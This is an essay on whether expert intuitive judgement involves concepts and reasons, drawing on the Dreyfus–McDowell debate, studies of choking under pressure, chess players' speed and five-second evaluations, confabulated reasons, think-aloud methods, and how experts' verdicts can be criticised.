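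Times Higher Education's *Thought in Action* criticises Montero for relying mostly on anecdote and assertion. The criticism is fair, but much of Dreyfus's evidence has the same weakness, since he too quotes what performers say about themselves. If Larry Bird's remark about his passes is evidence, so is a dancer's remark about her whispering. Montero's evidence shows that some experts think while they perform and believe that it helps them, but it can't show that they would have performed worse without thinking.

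One can also accept what the dancers say without agreeing that they are thinking in Montero's sense. *Letting the body find its way* (2022) uses dancers' descriptions to argue for a bodily kind of reflection, in which the dancer is fully conscious and exploring but lets her trained body lead. Dreyfus would have to deny that this is expertise at its best. McDowell would have to say whether the dancer could put what she explores into words, and "whoosh" is weak evidence that she could.

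### From movements to verdicts

The people in these experiments were performing physical movements, whereas the number theorist is reading. Unlike a golfer in mid-swing, she can stop at any line to think and then carry on. She can write down that the inequality looks wrong and then examine it. If examining it confuses her, she still has a record of her first verdict. Because she doesn't have to judge and check at the same moment, the dilemma that Dreyfus's claim seemed to create is much less serious for her than for a batter.

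What she attends to also matters. To do what the footballers did, she would have to attend to the process of reading, perhaps by noticing where her eyes went. When she looks hard at the inequality, she is attending to what she is judging, which seems more like a batter watching the ball. Nothing in the experiments suggests that this would make her judgement worse.

Beilock and Gray themselves warn against dividing skills simply into bodily and mental ones. They think the important difference is how much a skill depends on *working memory*, the limited capacity for holding and updating information from moment to moment. Choosing a strategy in sport depends on it heavily, while a well-practised putt hardly uses it. DeCaro and Beilock (2010), in *The Benefits and Perils of Attentional Control*, say that in most research, on tasks including reading comprehension and mathematics, people do better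 the more attention they can give. Following a proof step by step clearly belongs with these tasks, but suddenly sensing that something is wrong may not. At least in music, skilled readers can do some of their reading without full attention. Beilock and colleagues describe a 1972 study in which skilled pianists sight-read about as well as usual while repeating words they heard.

The experiment closest to judging an image comes from DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011), who asked people to sort items into artificial categories. People could learn some categories by finding a rule and holding it in mind. Other categories required them to combine several kinds of information, and psychologists think people learn these through procedural memory, without an explicit rule. The experimenters told some participants that they would film them and show the film to students and professors. These participants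 became worse at sorting the second kind of category, but not the first. This gives some reason to think that self-consciousness could do more harm to someone who judges images by their overall look than to someone who checks them against a rule.

But the categories were new to everyone, so nobody in the study had an expert's experience with them. Other participants were offered money on much the same terms as Gray's batters, and the offer did not harm the skills that supposedly run without working memory. Christensen and colleagues say that until someone explains why such offers harmed batting and putting but not these skills, we don't know which experiments to trust.

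Pilots provide some evidence from a real profession. Research by Prince and Salas, cited in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found that highly experienced pilots analyse their situation more than less experienced ones do, and that this helps them understand problems and respond quickly. The Dreyfus brothers based much of their theory on pilots. They could reply that a pilot with a problem is no longer absorbed, but the same would often apply to an expert who is judging whether something is wrong.

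People may also get used to watching themselves. Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes an experiment in which Beilock and Carr taught 54 people to putt. One group trained normally, another while listening for a word, and a third in front of a video camera. When the researchers tested them, only the third group putted as well as before. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) proposes that monitoring one's own mind can become automatic with practice. If so, a referee who often had to ask whether clumsy prose was putting her off might come to notice this effortlessly while still following the proof. The theory rests on computational models and on studies of practices such as attention training, so whether referees can learn to do this remains to be tested.

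## What fast chess shows about thought in expert judgement

Chess is easier to study than refereeing. Ratings measure players' skill, computer programs can score each move, and a clock can limit the time for thought. Dreyfus also used chess more than any other example. In *Mind over Machine*, he and his brother claimed that excellent players can play at five to ten seconds a move, or even faster, without playing much worse. They concluded that players at that speed must depend almost entirely on intuition and hardly at all on analysis. Neither the claim about speed nor the conclusion about deliberation is about concepts, so Dreyfus would need a further argument to use fast chess against McDowell.

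The studies below measure skill by *Elo rating*, which rises when a player wins and falls when she loses. Players rated above 2000 count as experts, and only a few dozen people in the world are above 2700. A player rated 100 points above her opponent can expect about 64 per cent of the total score in their games.

### Julio Kaplan adds numbers

The Dreyfus brothers supported their conclusion with a demonstration. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. The brothers reported that Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games, and that he still played fluid, coordinated chess even though the sums almost completely occupied his analytical mind.

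As an experiment, this has only one player and no comparison. Kaplan did not play the same opponent at the same speed without the sums, so nobody can tell how much they weakened his play. His opponent was weaker, so he could have played below his usual strength and still won. The brothers' short account includes neither the scores of the games nor the accuracy of his adding. If he neglected the sums whenever the position became difficult, he was analysing exactly when analysis would help.

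The kind of distraction also matters. Adding spoken numbers occupies inner speech, but looking ahead in chess mostly requires picturing where the pieces will be. Burns's master's thesis, *Expert Intuition under Time Pressure* (2025), describes an experiment by Frey and Adesman in which counting backwards did not significantly harm players' memory for positions. Saariluoma and Kalakoski used a more visual task, counting the corners of block letters, and found that it made chess performance worse. Kaplan may therefore have been able to look a move or two ahead while he added. The demonstration makes it hard to believe that he talked himself through each move, but that is a much weaker conclusion than the brothers drew.

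### How much strength survives at speed

Better evidence about speed comes from a 1988 study by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, summarised in *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023). The study compared moves from speed games, at about 5 seconds a move, with moves from standard games, at about 120 seconds. Masters kept up the quality of their moves in the speed games, but Class B players (rated between 1600 and 1800) did not.

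The Dreyfus model predicts this difference. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* places even class A players, one grade higher, at the stage of competence. Such players should play worse when they lose the time to plan, and masters should not.

In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find the blunders that 23 grandmasters made in slow games and in rapid ones. Even these players made more blunders in the rapid games, and worse ones. Chabris and Hearst concluded that looking ahead matters more to chess skill than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet replied that their results were not clear-cut and could also support the view that pattern recognition matters most.

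These two findings are compatible because Calderwood and her colleagues looked at the general quality of moves, whereas Chabris and Hearst looked for serious mistakes. A master could play 39 moves in a speed game as well as ever and then lose a rook on the fortieth. The average quality of his moves would hardly change, but he would probably lose the game.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether one drop in performance was large or small. When Garry Kasparov played several opponents at once, and so had less time for each move, his performance fell from a rating of about 2750 to 2646. Gobet and Simon called this a slight decrease and took it to show that time for calculation makes little difference. Van Harreveld and his colleagues considered it significant because, when they wrote, it would have moved the world's strongest player down to about 60th place. Both descriptions are fair, since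 Kasparov still played better than nearly everyone else but clearly worse than he did with more time.

Burns compared 200 games from a championship for one-minute chess with 200 games from a championship for fifteen-minute chess, all played in 2023. In a one-minute game, a player has on average 1.2 seconds for each move. Moves in the longer games were more accurate, as measured by a chess program. Burns had reasoned that there should be no difference if intuition is a defining feature of expertise. That test is too strict, since intuition could supply most of an expert's skill and analysis the rest. The two tournaments may also have had different players. Still, the result counts against the idea that top players lose nothing by playing faster.

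### First moves and second thoughts

Researchers can also test whether a player improves on her own first idea. In 2012, Moxley and colleagues let players think about each position for five minutes and compared the first move each player mentioned with the one the player finally chose. According to Chassy and colleagues, stronger players mentioned better first moves, but in complex positions players at every level tended to find something better with more thought. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 per cent of the differences in skill between players, and the quality of the final move for 15.2 per cent. So players' final moves were a better guide to their skill than their first ideas were. This is hard to explain if deliberation only helps people who haven't yet become experts.

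Chassy and colleagues point out that players in such studies usually spend a couple of minutes familiarising themselves with the position before they propose any move. The "first move" was therefore not a first impression, and the experiment may have underestimated how much thought adds. The experiment also doesn't show whether the best players would gain anything from more thought, because the stronger group had an average rating of 2194.

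Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested both points with 34 players, most of whom were competing in a university championship in Budapest. Ten were masters, with an average rating of 2506. Fourteen, whom the researchers called experts, averaged 2227, and ten "advanced" players averaged 1659. Each player saw four positions, two that called for *tactics*, where a short sequence of forcing moves is decisive, and two that called for *strategy*, or long-term planning. The players had 15 seconds to write down the best move and another 45 seconds to list other candidates. After four more minutes they could keep their first choice or change it. Two grandmasters, with help from a chess program, scored the moves from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best move.

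The average score across all three groups rose from 3.05 for the fast choices to 3.36 for the slow ones. The experts and advanced players accounted for the improvement, while the masters did equally well both times. The masters' first candidate was also better than their second and third, which was not true of the other two groups. Medvegy and colleagues concluded that an expert's first thought is usually a good one.

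However, their statistics do not firmly establish that masters benefit less from extra time than other players do, because the difference in benefit between the groups fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). With ten masters and four positions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even equal scores would not show that the masters kept their first moves, because a player can replace one good move with another.

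In a later replication, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same four positions to 92 players recruited through the German chess association, most of them weaker than the masters in Budapest. Three of the original researchers worked on the replication. The players kept their first move as their final choice in 37.3 per cent of cases, more often in the strategic positions (47 per cent) than in the tactical ones (28 per cent). Their first moves were not reliably better than the other candidates they listed.

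Raab and colleagues interpret this as some support for a rule of thumb called *take the first*, according to which experienced people think of their best option first and usually choose it. But these players changed their minds more than half the time, whereas people in the 2003 study that introduced the rule kept their first option more than 60 per cent of the time.

The replication also concludes that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. On the grandmasters' scale, fast moves averaged 2.32 and slow moves 2.93. In the tactical positions, the average rose from 2.22 to 3.11. Raab and colleagues do report that stronger players gained less from the extra time, as in the earlier study. The safest reading of the three experiments is that deliberation helps most players a good deal, especially with tactics, but that nobody has yet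 tested enough masters to say how much it helps them.

### Verdicts after five seconds

A player may find a good move by looking at one corner of the board, without judging who is winning. But the number theorist who rejected a step in a proof was making a judgement, so the most relevant experiment is one that asked players for judgements.

Chassy and colleagues showed 63 players chess positions for five seconds each. After each position disappeared, the player judged which side stood better on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for White, through equality, to a decisive advantage for Black. Chess books use the same scale, so the task was familiar. The researchers counted how many steps each answer was from the evaluation of a strong chess program.

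Earlier researchers had also asked players to evaluate positions, but gave them between ten seconds and three minutes, and none of those players had reached a rating of 2000. Everyone in the new study was rated above or very close to 2000. Seventeen were above 2600, including eight of the 39 players in the world then above 2700. The 56 positions came from recent games between strong players, excluding the most famous games because participants might have read evaluations of them. No king was in check or about to be mated.

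Stronger players made smaller errors:

| Group | Players | Average rating | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 |

Rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error between players. Response times were much the same in all four groups, so the stronger players did not do better by taking longer. Most answers came within two and a half seconds of the position disappearing, and skill still predicted accuracy among answers given in under a second.

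This is the best evidence that expert verdicts can come quickly and still reflect skill, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct. Each of the seven evaluations was right for eight of the 56 positions, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have been wrong by an average of 1.71 steps. The candidate masters, who are very good players, were only slightly closer, and even the world-class players were typically more than one step out. Someone who answered at random would have done much worse, at about 2.29 steps, so the players were responding to what they saw. But a candidate master's five-second impression was not a reliable guide to who was winning.

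Chassy and colleagues also used the experiment to test how experts form an overall impression. They argued that if the Dreyfus brothers are right and experts take in a position as an unanalysable whole, the number of pieces on the board should make no difference. If players instead build up the whole from chunks, a crowded board should be harder, because they have more chunks to recognise in the same time. The average error was 1.31 steps for simple positions, which had about 16 pieces, and 1.50 for complex ones, which had about 25. This result favours the chunk explanation.

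But the Dreyfus brothers never said that all wholes are equally easy to judge. Someone who recognises a face at once may still do so less well in poor light. An expert who compares the whole position with others she has met might do worse on a crowded board simply because a crowded board can differ from those positions in more ways. The result fits Gobet and Chassy's theory better, but it doesn't rule out the view that experts compare whole positions.

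The players also did worse when one side had a large advantage. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts have little reason to study lopsided positions, because players usually resign them. The scale could explain at least part of this. An answer can be at most three steps out if the right one is "equal", but up to six if it is "a decisive advantage for White", so even random guesses would be further out, on average, for lopsided positions.

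A more important question is whether five seconds leaves time for reasoning. Chess manuals tell players to compare factors such as the two sides' material, king safety and pawn structure. Chassy and colleagues reply that counting up to 24 pieces at a normal speed of speech would alone take longer than five seconds, and that manuals don't explain how to combine the results. This is a good argument against a spoken checklist but a weaker one against all explicit thought, because a strong player can notice that Black is missing a rook without counting, and could base her verdict on that one thought.

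### Deliberation in very fast games

In fast games, players don't divide their time equally among their moves. Chang and Lane (2016) studied games in which each player had five minutes for the whole game. They found that stronger players searched more than weaker ones even at this speed, and that players sometimes spent more than a minute and a half on a single move. An average of five seconds a move therefore doesn't show that anyone played without deliberating. A player can make her opening moves from memory and keep nearly all her time for difficult positions. This weakens the conclusion Dreyfus could draw from Calderwood's masters, who may have kept up the quality of their play partly by thinking at the right moments.

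Montero (2018), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, likewise argues that even games in which each player has only one minute involve conscious thought and deliberation. She relies on her own two small studies of chess players, on players' reports about their own games, and on theoretical grounds for separating automatic skills from consciously controlled ones. She presents the work partly as an invitation to larger studies, which is appropriate because a small sample could show at most that some players sometimes deliberate at this speed.

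Players could plausibly deliberate even in very fast chess. Deliberation means consciously weighing options or consequences, and a thought such as "if I take, he takes back" needs only a few seconds. A player who averages 1.2 seconds a move can make several moves almost instantly and then spend four or five seconds on the next. It would be much harder to show that she deliberates about *every* move, or that her brief thoughts improve her play.

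Cory Evans, an expert at very fast chess who has written with Montero, thinks that a player may deliberate extremely quickly even with half a second left. The grandmaster who told Dreyfus that his arm sometimes moved before he had taken in the position seems to be a clear exception, but he may have been using a figure of speech or making a move he had planned earlier. The second suggestion is a good one, because he may have decided on the move while his opponent was thinking.

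Dreyfus could concede much here without abandoning his general picture. Dreyfus and Rousse quote a passage from *Mind over Machine* saying that a chess master sometimes senses opportunities beyond what he can immediately see, and then calculates. Gobet (2018) was not satisfied and asked why the Dreyfus brothers had ignored de Groot's evidence in that book and in later work. De Groot had asked players to think aloud while choosing a move, and Gobet thinks the records bear directly on whether chess experts think analytically. If the brothers accept that masters calculate whenever a position is hard, serious chess becomes a poor example of absorbed coping, because hard positions are common in it.

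Montero also argues against McDowell, who shares Dreyfus's assumption that experts often act without deliberating. But her argument is much less of a problem for McDowell, because he holds that concepts are involved whether or not a person deliberates. If she is right, McDowell only has to withdraw an unnecessary concession, while Dreyfus can no longer use his favourite example. Her argument doesn't refute either man's view of absorbed coping itself, because a player who is deliberating is not absorbed in the relevant sense.

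### Whether chess intuitions are rational

Dreyfus accepts that chess players analyse, but he thinks all their analysis depends on an intuitive grasp of the position which has nothing to do with reasons. In 2011 Montero and Evans replied that even this grasp is entirely rational. According to *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), Gobet's commentary on their paper, they meant that players can justify what they do. Suppose a player puts her rook on an open file, a column with no pawns in it, without a moment's thought. If asked why, she can say that the rook controls the file from there.

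Players also seem to remember explicit principles for much longer than the Dreyfus model suggests. In the 1970s Kaplan, the master who added numbers for the Dreyfus brothers, trained a younger player for international competition and taught him a rule that he still remembered about thirty years later. Experts who teach each other rules evidently think the rules are relevant to how they play, though a player may remember a rule without using it.

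Gobet thought both sides were too extreme. In his commentary, he argues that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, and that both involve perception. He adds that experiments and players' own descriptions lead to similar conclusions, although philosophers sometimes treat the two as irreconcilable. He also criticises both sides for ignoring emotion. This is unfair to Dreyfus, who holds that learners need emotional involvement to get beyond competence.

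Gobet's middle position, that experts mix intuition and search, is probably right about how people play chess. It doesn't settle the philosophical question, because Dreyfus and McDowell could both accept it and would still disagree about whether the intuitive part involves concepts.

Montero and Evans address that question, but a player's ability to justify a move is not enough to answer it. Her justification may explain why the move is good without explaining how she came to make it. Anyone with a chess program can find good reasons for a move that a grandmaster played by instinct, or even for one that a beginner played by accident. Gobet's program CHUMP picks moves by matching patterns, and a commentator could justify its better ones too. To show that the player's intuition was rational, Montero and Evans need to show that she was acting on the reason she gives when she moved. The rook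 example makes this likely, because players learn to use rooks to control files, but it doesn't prove it.

The experiments on speed cannot prove that experts' intuitive judgement is nonconceptual, since a person can apply a concept as quickly as she can read a word. The experiments on deliberation don't prove it either. If players do better with extra time, that shows that thinking helps, but not whether they were already using concepts before they started to think.

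The five-second verdicts come closest. "White has a clear advantage" is a claim that a player can assert, doubt or argue about, and must understand to choose sensibly from a list of seven. The experiment therefore shows that experts can reach a verdict with conceptual content after a very brief look, and that its accuracy depends on their skill. Dreyfus can accept this, because he denies only that concepts were involved in the fluent perception that led to the verdict. Players would have filled in the scale the same way whether or not he is right.

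A researcher might learn more by stopping a one-minute game without warning, covering the board, and asking a player what her last move was meant to do. A correct answer alone would prove little, because a strong player can often work out the purpose of a move from the position. So the researcher should also ask her about moves that an equally strong player had made in similar games. If she explained her own moves no faster and no more accurately than the other player's, she would probably be working out her reasons afterwards. If she explained her own much better, that would suggest that she had known what she was doing as she did it. Dreyfus could still say that this knowledge was not conceptual until somebody asked, but he could no longer say that no subject is present to have it at such speeds.

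## Whether experts can say truly why they judged as they did

A chess player who can immediately explain the purpose of her move may still be wrong about what made her choose it. McDowell and Dreyfus disagree about how far to trust such explanations. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McDowell thinks that even a chess master absorbed in a game understands what he is doing and can give his reasons for a move. In his 2005 address, which *Battle of Myths* (2019) quotes, Dreyfus calls the expert's account "a rationalization" drawn from rules she once followed. On his view, a master who sincerely says he moved his knight to control the centre may just be repeating an old lesson.

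### Simple reasons and detailed ones

The Notre Dame review contains the most damaging objection to McDowell on this point. Routledge, which published the 2013 volume, credits the review to Wayne Christensen, who helped develop the Mesh theory of skill. Christensen accepts that experts can usually report what he calls "banal facts" about what they did. Chuck Knoblauch could truthfully say that he threw to first base to get the runner out. But he could say this about every throw to first, including the wild ones, so it can't explain why he released the ball at one moment and not slightly later. If Dreyfus is right, the sensitivities that explain the timing were never available to Knoblauch's thought, and any detailed account he gave afterwards would be a reconstruction.

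Knoblauch's simple reason is still a good enough explanation of why he threw to first instead of holding the ball, but Christensen is asking why the throw went just as it did.

*Two Forms of Deliberation* discusses one of Dreyfus's favourite examples, which shows the same gap. People who step into a lift stand a suitable distance from the other passengers without thinking about it. A passenger could say that she stood by the wall to avoid crowding anyone, but she probably couldn't say why she stopped there and not ten centimetres further in. Nobody taught her a rule, and the right distance depends on the size of the lift and how full it is.

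McDowell can reply that the details belong to a larger action, which the person does understand. That seems enough for the lift, but it is less satisfying for experts, whose expertise often lies in the details. Anyone who knows the rules of baseball can say why a fielder throws to first, and a student could tell the number theorist's colleague that a step is wrong because it claims too much. But the colleague wants to know why the number theorist stopped at this inequality after passing forty others that looked much like it.

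Taylor Carman's example of conversation raises a related difficulty. People in conversation respond to changes of tempo and mood that they would find hard to describe. They are also guided by how long someone has been speaking and whose turn it is to give something back. Gehrman and Schwenkler give the similar example of a lecturer on a familiar topic, who varies her pace and emphasis as she watches the class react. If the students became restless, she might speed up and could give their restlessness as her reason, but she would find it much harder to say what it looked like.

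Christensen concludes from Carman's example that McDowell has a problem even if Dreyfus's account of absorption is wrong, because an experience can include both things a person could easily think about and things she can hardly articulate. But being hard to describe is a matter of degree. Actors and comedians often discuss timing, and seem to get better at it. Carman's example shows that most of us can't say much about what guides us in conversation, but it doesn't show that nobody could learn to.

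Christensen thinks experts may sometimes have a partial but quite detailed understanding of what they do. They could work out ideas while practising and reviewing past performances, then use those ideas while performing. But according to Mesh, automatic processes control most of the execution, so if Mesh is right, we should expect experts to report their strategy fairly well and its execution badly.

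### Sincere reports that are false

The cricket batsmen who were sure that they kept their eye on the ball fit this expectation. In 2000, Michael Land and Peter McLeod tested three batsmen, ranging from a professional to a weak amateur. Each wore a camera that recorded where he looked while a machine bowled to him at about 25 metres a second. The batsmen watched the ball leave the machine, then moved their eyes ahead to where they expected it to bounce and waited for it there. After the bounce they followed it again for up to about a fifth of a second. The best batsman moved his eyes ahead sooner than the weakest.

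In 2013, David Mann and colleagues compared two of the best batsmen in the world with two club players. The elite pair tended to move their eyes ahead twice, first to the bounce and then to the point where the ball would meet the bat. This let them see the ball as they hit it. So when the best players say they watch the ball all the way onto the bat, they may be wrong only about "all the way".

The samples are tiny, though the eye movements were so regular that this may not matter much. A greater limitation is that the batsmen's mistake was about where they were looking. A batsman could make that mistake and still be right that he stepped forward because the ball was going to land close to him.

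Psychologists have also found people giving false reasons. In their 1977 paper "Telling More Than We Can Know", Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, and said which was best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining her choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

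Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by working out what a plausible reason would be. They pointed out that observers who had only heard a description of a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. If the participants had found the real cause by introspection, their explanations should have been more accurate than the observers'.

The stockings example is less decisive than it seems. Suppose a shopper said she had chosen her pair because it felt smoother. It may have felt smoother to her, perhaps because she handled it last, and she may have chosen it for that reason. Her report would then be true, though she didn't know what had made the pair feel smoother. Similarly, the number theorist may reject a step because it looks too strong to her, without knowing that the clumsy prose around it makes it look that way.

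An experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. Each participant judged 15 pairs. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per participant, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they said afterwards they had suspected. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they hadn't made. One man explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

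The earrings can't have been what made him choose her. Johansson and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave after a swap with those they gave for their real choices, and found no clear difference in how specific, confident or emotional they were. So a listener can't pick out a false report by how it sounds, but this doesn't show that the ordinary reports were false too.

None of these people were experts in what they were judging. They had probably never had to defend a preference between two strangers' faces, whereas a mathematician regularly defends her judgements and finds out when she is wrong. That might make her reports of her reasons more accurate. But it also gives her many respectable explanations to draw on, and Dreyfus would say that this only makes her rationalizations more convincing.

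### Reports that hold up

Carman and Zahavi both warn that reflecting on an experience can distort it. Zahavi thinks reflection is still valuable as long as people remember this danger. Christensen replies that remembering it isn't enough, and that researchers need to investigate experience systematically. Psychologists have several methods for doing so, and some give better results than one would expect from the stockings experiment.

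The best-known method is thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people who think aloud put into words whatever they are attending to in short-term memory at that moment. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might mutter "six fours, twenty-four, carry two". She doesn't have to explain herself or remember anything she wasn't already using. If an interviewer asks her *why* she is doing it that way, she has to retrieve or make up further information, and this can change what she does next.

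In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people thinking aloud with people doing the same task in silence. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people performed, with an average correlation of −0.03. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking did change their performance, usually for the better.

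This result answers the worry that speaking disturbs the thinking it is meant to reveal. It doesn't show that the reports are true or complete, since a person could leave out something important and perform as before. Psychologists distinguish such omissions from fabrications, and usually consider fabrications more serious because researchers will analyse them as if they were real thoughts. Some psychologists think speaking interferes with certain tasks, especially *insight problems*, whose solution tends to come suddenly. That exception matters here because an intuitive verdict also comes suddenly.

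Thinking aloud can at least help to show whether someone reflected before answering. In research published in 2023, 201 people thought aloud while they answered trick questions that had a tempting wrong answer. Most who answered correctly had reflected first, and most who gave the tempting answer had not, though there were exceptions in both groups. Again, speaking didn't affect how well they did. Researchers could use the same method to check Dreyfus's claim that an expert judged without deliberating, but they would learn much less about *why* she judged as she did. If an inequality just looks wrong to her, "that looks wrong" may be all she can report, because whatever made it look wrong never passed through her short-term memory.

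A careful interview may help people report more accurately how they made a choice. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the swapped photographs, but helped some participants to describe their choice before asking them to explain it. The interviewer brought them back to the moment of choosing and asked what they had looked at and in what order, without asking for reasons. With this help, participants noticed the swap in 80 per cent of cases. This suggests that many people remembered how they had chosen but didn't consult that memory when just asked why. Or the interview may simply have fixed the chosen face in their memory. Either way, participants who noticed the swap no longer gave false reasons for their choice.

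Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used a related method to interview nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. But when the interviewers took them through particular cases they remembered, the nurses described a range of signs, including some that weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nobody had taught the nurses the unpublished signs, so they can't have been reciting rules from their training, as Dreyfus's account of rationalization would suggest they were. They might still have worked the signs out during the interview from what they remembered about the babies.

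To find out whether experts use the cues they report, researchers need to compare those cues with the experts' verdicts. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar did something close to this in 1987 with people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Professional sorters look at each chick for less than half a second and are right about 98 per cent of the time, and philosophers often cite them as experts who have no idea how they do it. Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed and observed a man who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years. From this they derived a simple instruction to check whether a particular small structure was convex, rather than flat or concave.

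They then showed 18 photographs to people who had never sorted chicks, and these people did only slightly better than chance. After reading the instruction, they did about as well as a group of professionals. They also came to agree with the professionals about individual photographs, including difficult ones, and the correlation between the two groups' answers rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The simplest explanation is that the professionals were using the shape too. The agreement doesn't quite prove this, because two groups who get most photographs right will tend to agree whatever method they use. But the results make it hard to maintain that what guides these experts could never be put into words. It took an outsider to find the words, which fits Dreyfus's view that experts are poor guides to their own skill.

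### What a reason has to do

Philosophers and psychologists who ask whether experts know their reasons don't always say which of three things they mean. An hour after she stopped at the inequality, the number theorist said, "The constant has to depend on *n*, and here it doesn't." This reason *justifies* her verdict if it shows that the step is wrong. It *caused* her verdict if the missing *n* was what stopped her. It is *complete* if it includes everything that made her stop.

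We can't expect anyone to give a complete account of how they reached a judgement. Someone who adds up a column of figures on paper can show her working, but she can't say how she knew that seven and eight make fifteen. If a judgement were open to reasons only when the person who made it could trace all its causes, arithmetic wouldn't be open to reasons either. Christensen's objection therefore weakens McDowell's claim that experience is open to thought throughout more than it weakens the idea that people can criticise an expert's verdict.

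A complete list of considerations could even misrepresent a person's reasons. *Two Forms of Deliberation* explains that, for McDowell, a wise person's reason for acting can *silence* other considerations, so that in the circumstances they are not reasons at all. Suppose a man stays with his upset friend and misses a party. He knows about the party and would have enjoyed it, but he doesn't weigh it against his friend's distress. If he mentioned the party when explaining why he stayed, he would sound as though he had hesitated.

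The number theorist's colleague can criticise her verdict using only reasons that bear on whether the step is correct. If he shows her that an earlier lemma makes the constant independent of *n*, her reason fails, whatever was going on in her mind when she first stopped. A commentator can likewise justify a chess move without knowing how the player found it. The shoppers' false reports wouldn't matter either, because we can test the claim that one of two identical pairs of stockings is better made by examining the stockings.

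The cause of a judgement matters when we are assessing the person who made it. *Two Forms of Deliberation* quotes Aristotle's distinction between skill and virtue. The product of a skill need only turn out well, but an act is justly done only if the person also knows what she is doing and chooses it for its own sake. A referee who rejects a paper because she dislikes its author, and only then finds a serious mistake in it, has reached the right verdict but has still treated the author unfairly. Nobody could criticise her for that unfairness without knowing, or at least suspecting, why she rejected the paper.

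It doesn't follow that she must be able to report the cause herself. According to the same essay, people can answer for habits they acquired without reasoning only if those habits can respond to reason. Aristotle compares this part of the soul to something "capable of listening". To listen in this sense, the referee must be able to understand the charge of unfairness and change how she judges. She could do that even if a colleague was the first to notice the pattern in her past reports. Her own account of her motives would be one piece of evidence about them, and perhaps not the best. The same is true of people's explanations of how they recognised a text as AI-written.

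A false report of the cause can still mislead a critic. Suppose the colleague shows that the constant is fine, and the number theorist accepts this but remains sure that the step is wrong. She may just be stubborn, or she may have been responding all along to a different fault that neither of them has found. He can't tell which from her first explanation, and he would be wrong to conclude that her verdict has no support just because the reason she gave has failed.

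But a reason that played no part at the start can come to support a verdict later. In 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported that people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when they had to choose again. Believing they had chosen it seems to have changed what they liked, though the experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the reasons they had given. Similarly, the constant may have become the number theorist's real reason for her verdict by the time she mentions it. Her colleague can find out by answering her point about the constant and seeing whether she changes her mind.

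## How an intuitive verdict can be criticised and corrected

When the number theorist's colleague answers her point about the constant, he gives her a reason to change her mind. He could instead look up how often she has been right before and decide how much weight to give her verdict. Or he could train her by telling her after each verdict whether it was correct and waiting for her judgement to improve. All three responses might reduce mistakes, but only giving her a reason is rational criticism.

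### Weighing a verdict by its record

A useful record of a reviewer's verdicts has to show how often she objects to flawed proofs and how often she objects to sound ones. The percentage of correct verdicts alone can mislead, because if nine proofs in ten were flawed, a reviewer who rejected everything unread would be right 90 per cent of the time.

Often nobody has kept a record of an expert's past verdicts, but a critic can still examine the conditions in which the expert learned and works. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an intuition deserves trust if the person works in surroundings with regular cues and has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A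 burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander can learn to sense the danger, even without ever identifying the sign. A trader can't learn to sense which shares will rise, because prices would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

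An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as convinced about the next candidate.

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed mathematicians among the professionals who develop real expertise, and clinical psychologists and court judges among those who perform poorly. But Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert in only some of what they do. An auditor may be good with unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud. Likewise, a mathematician's good record with human proofs may be weak evidence of how she will do with proofs from a machine.

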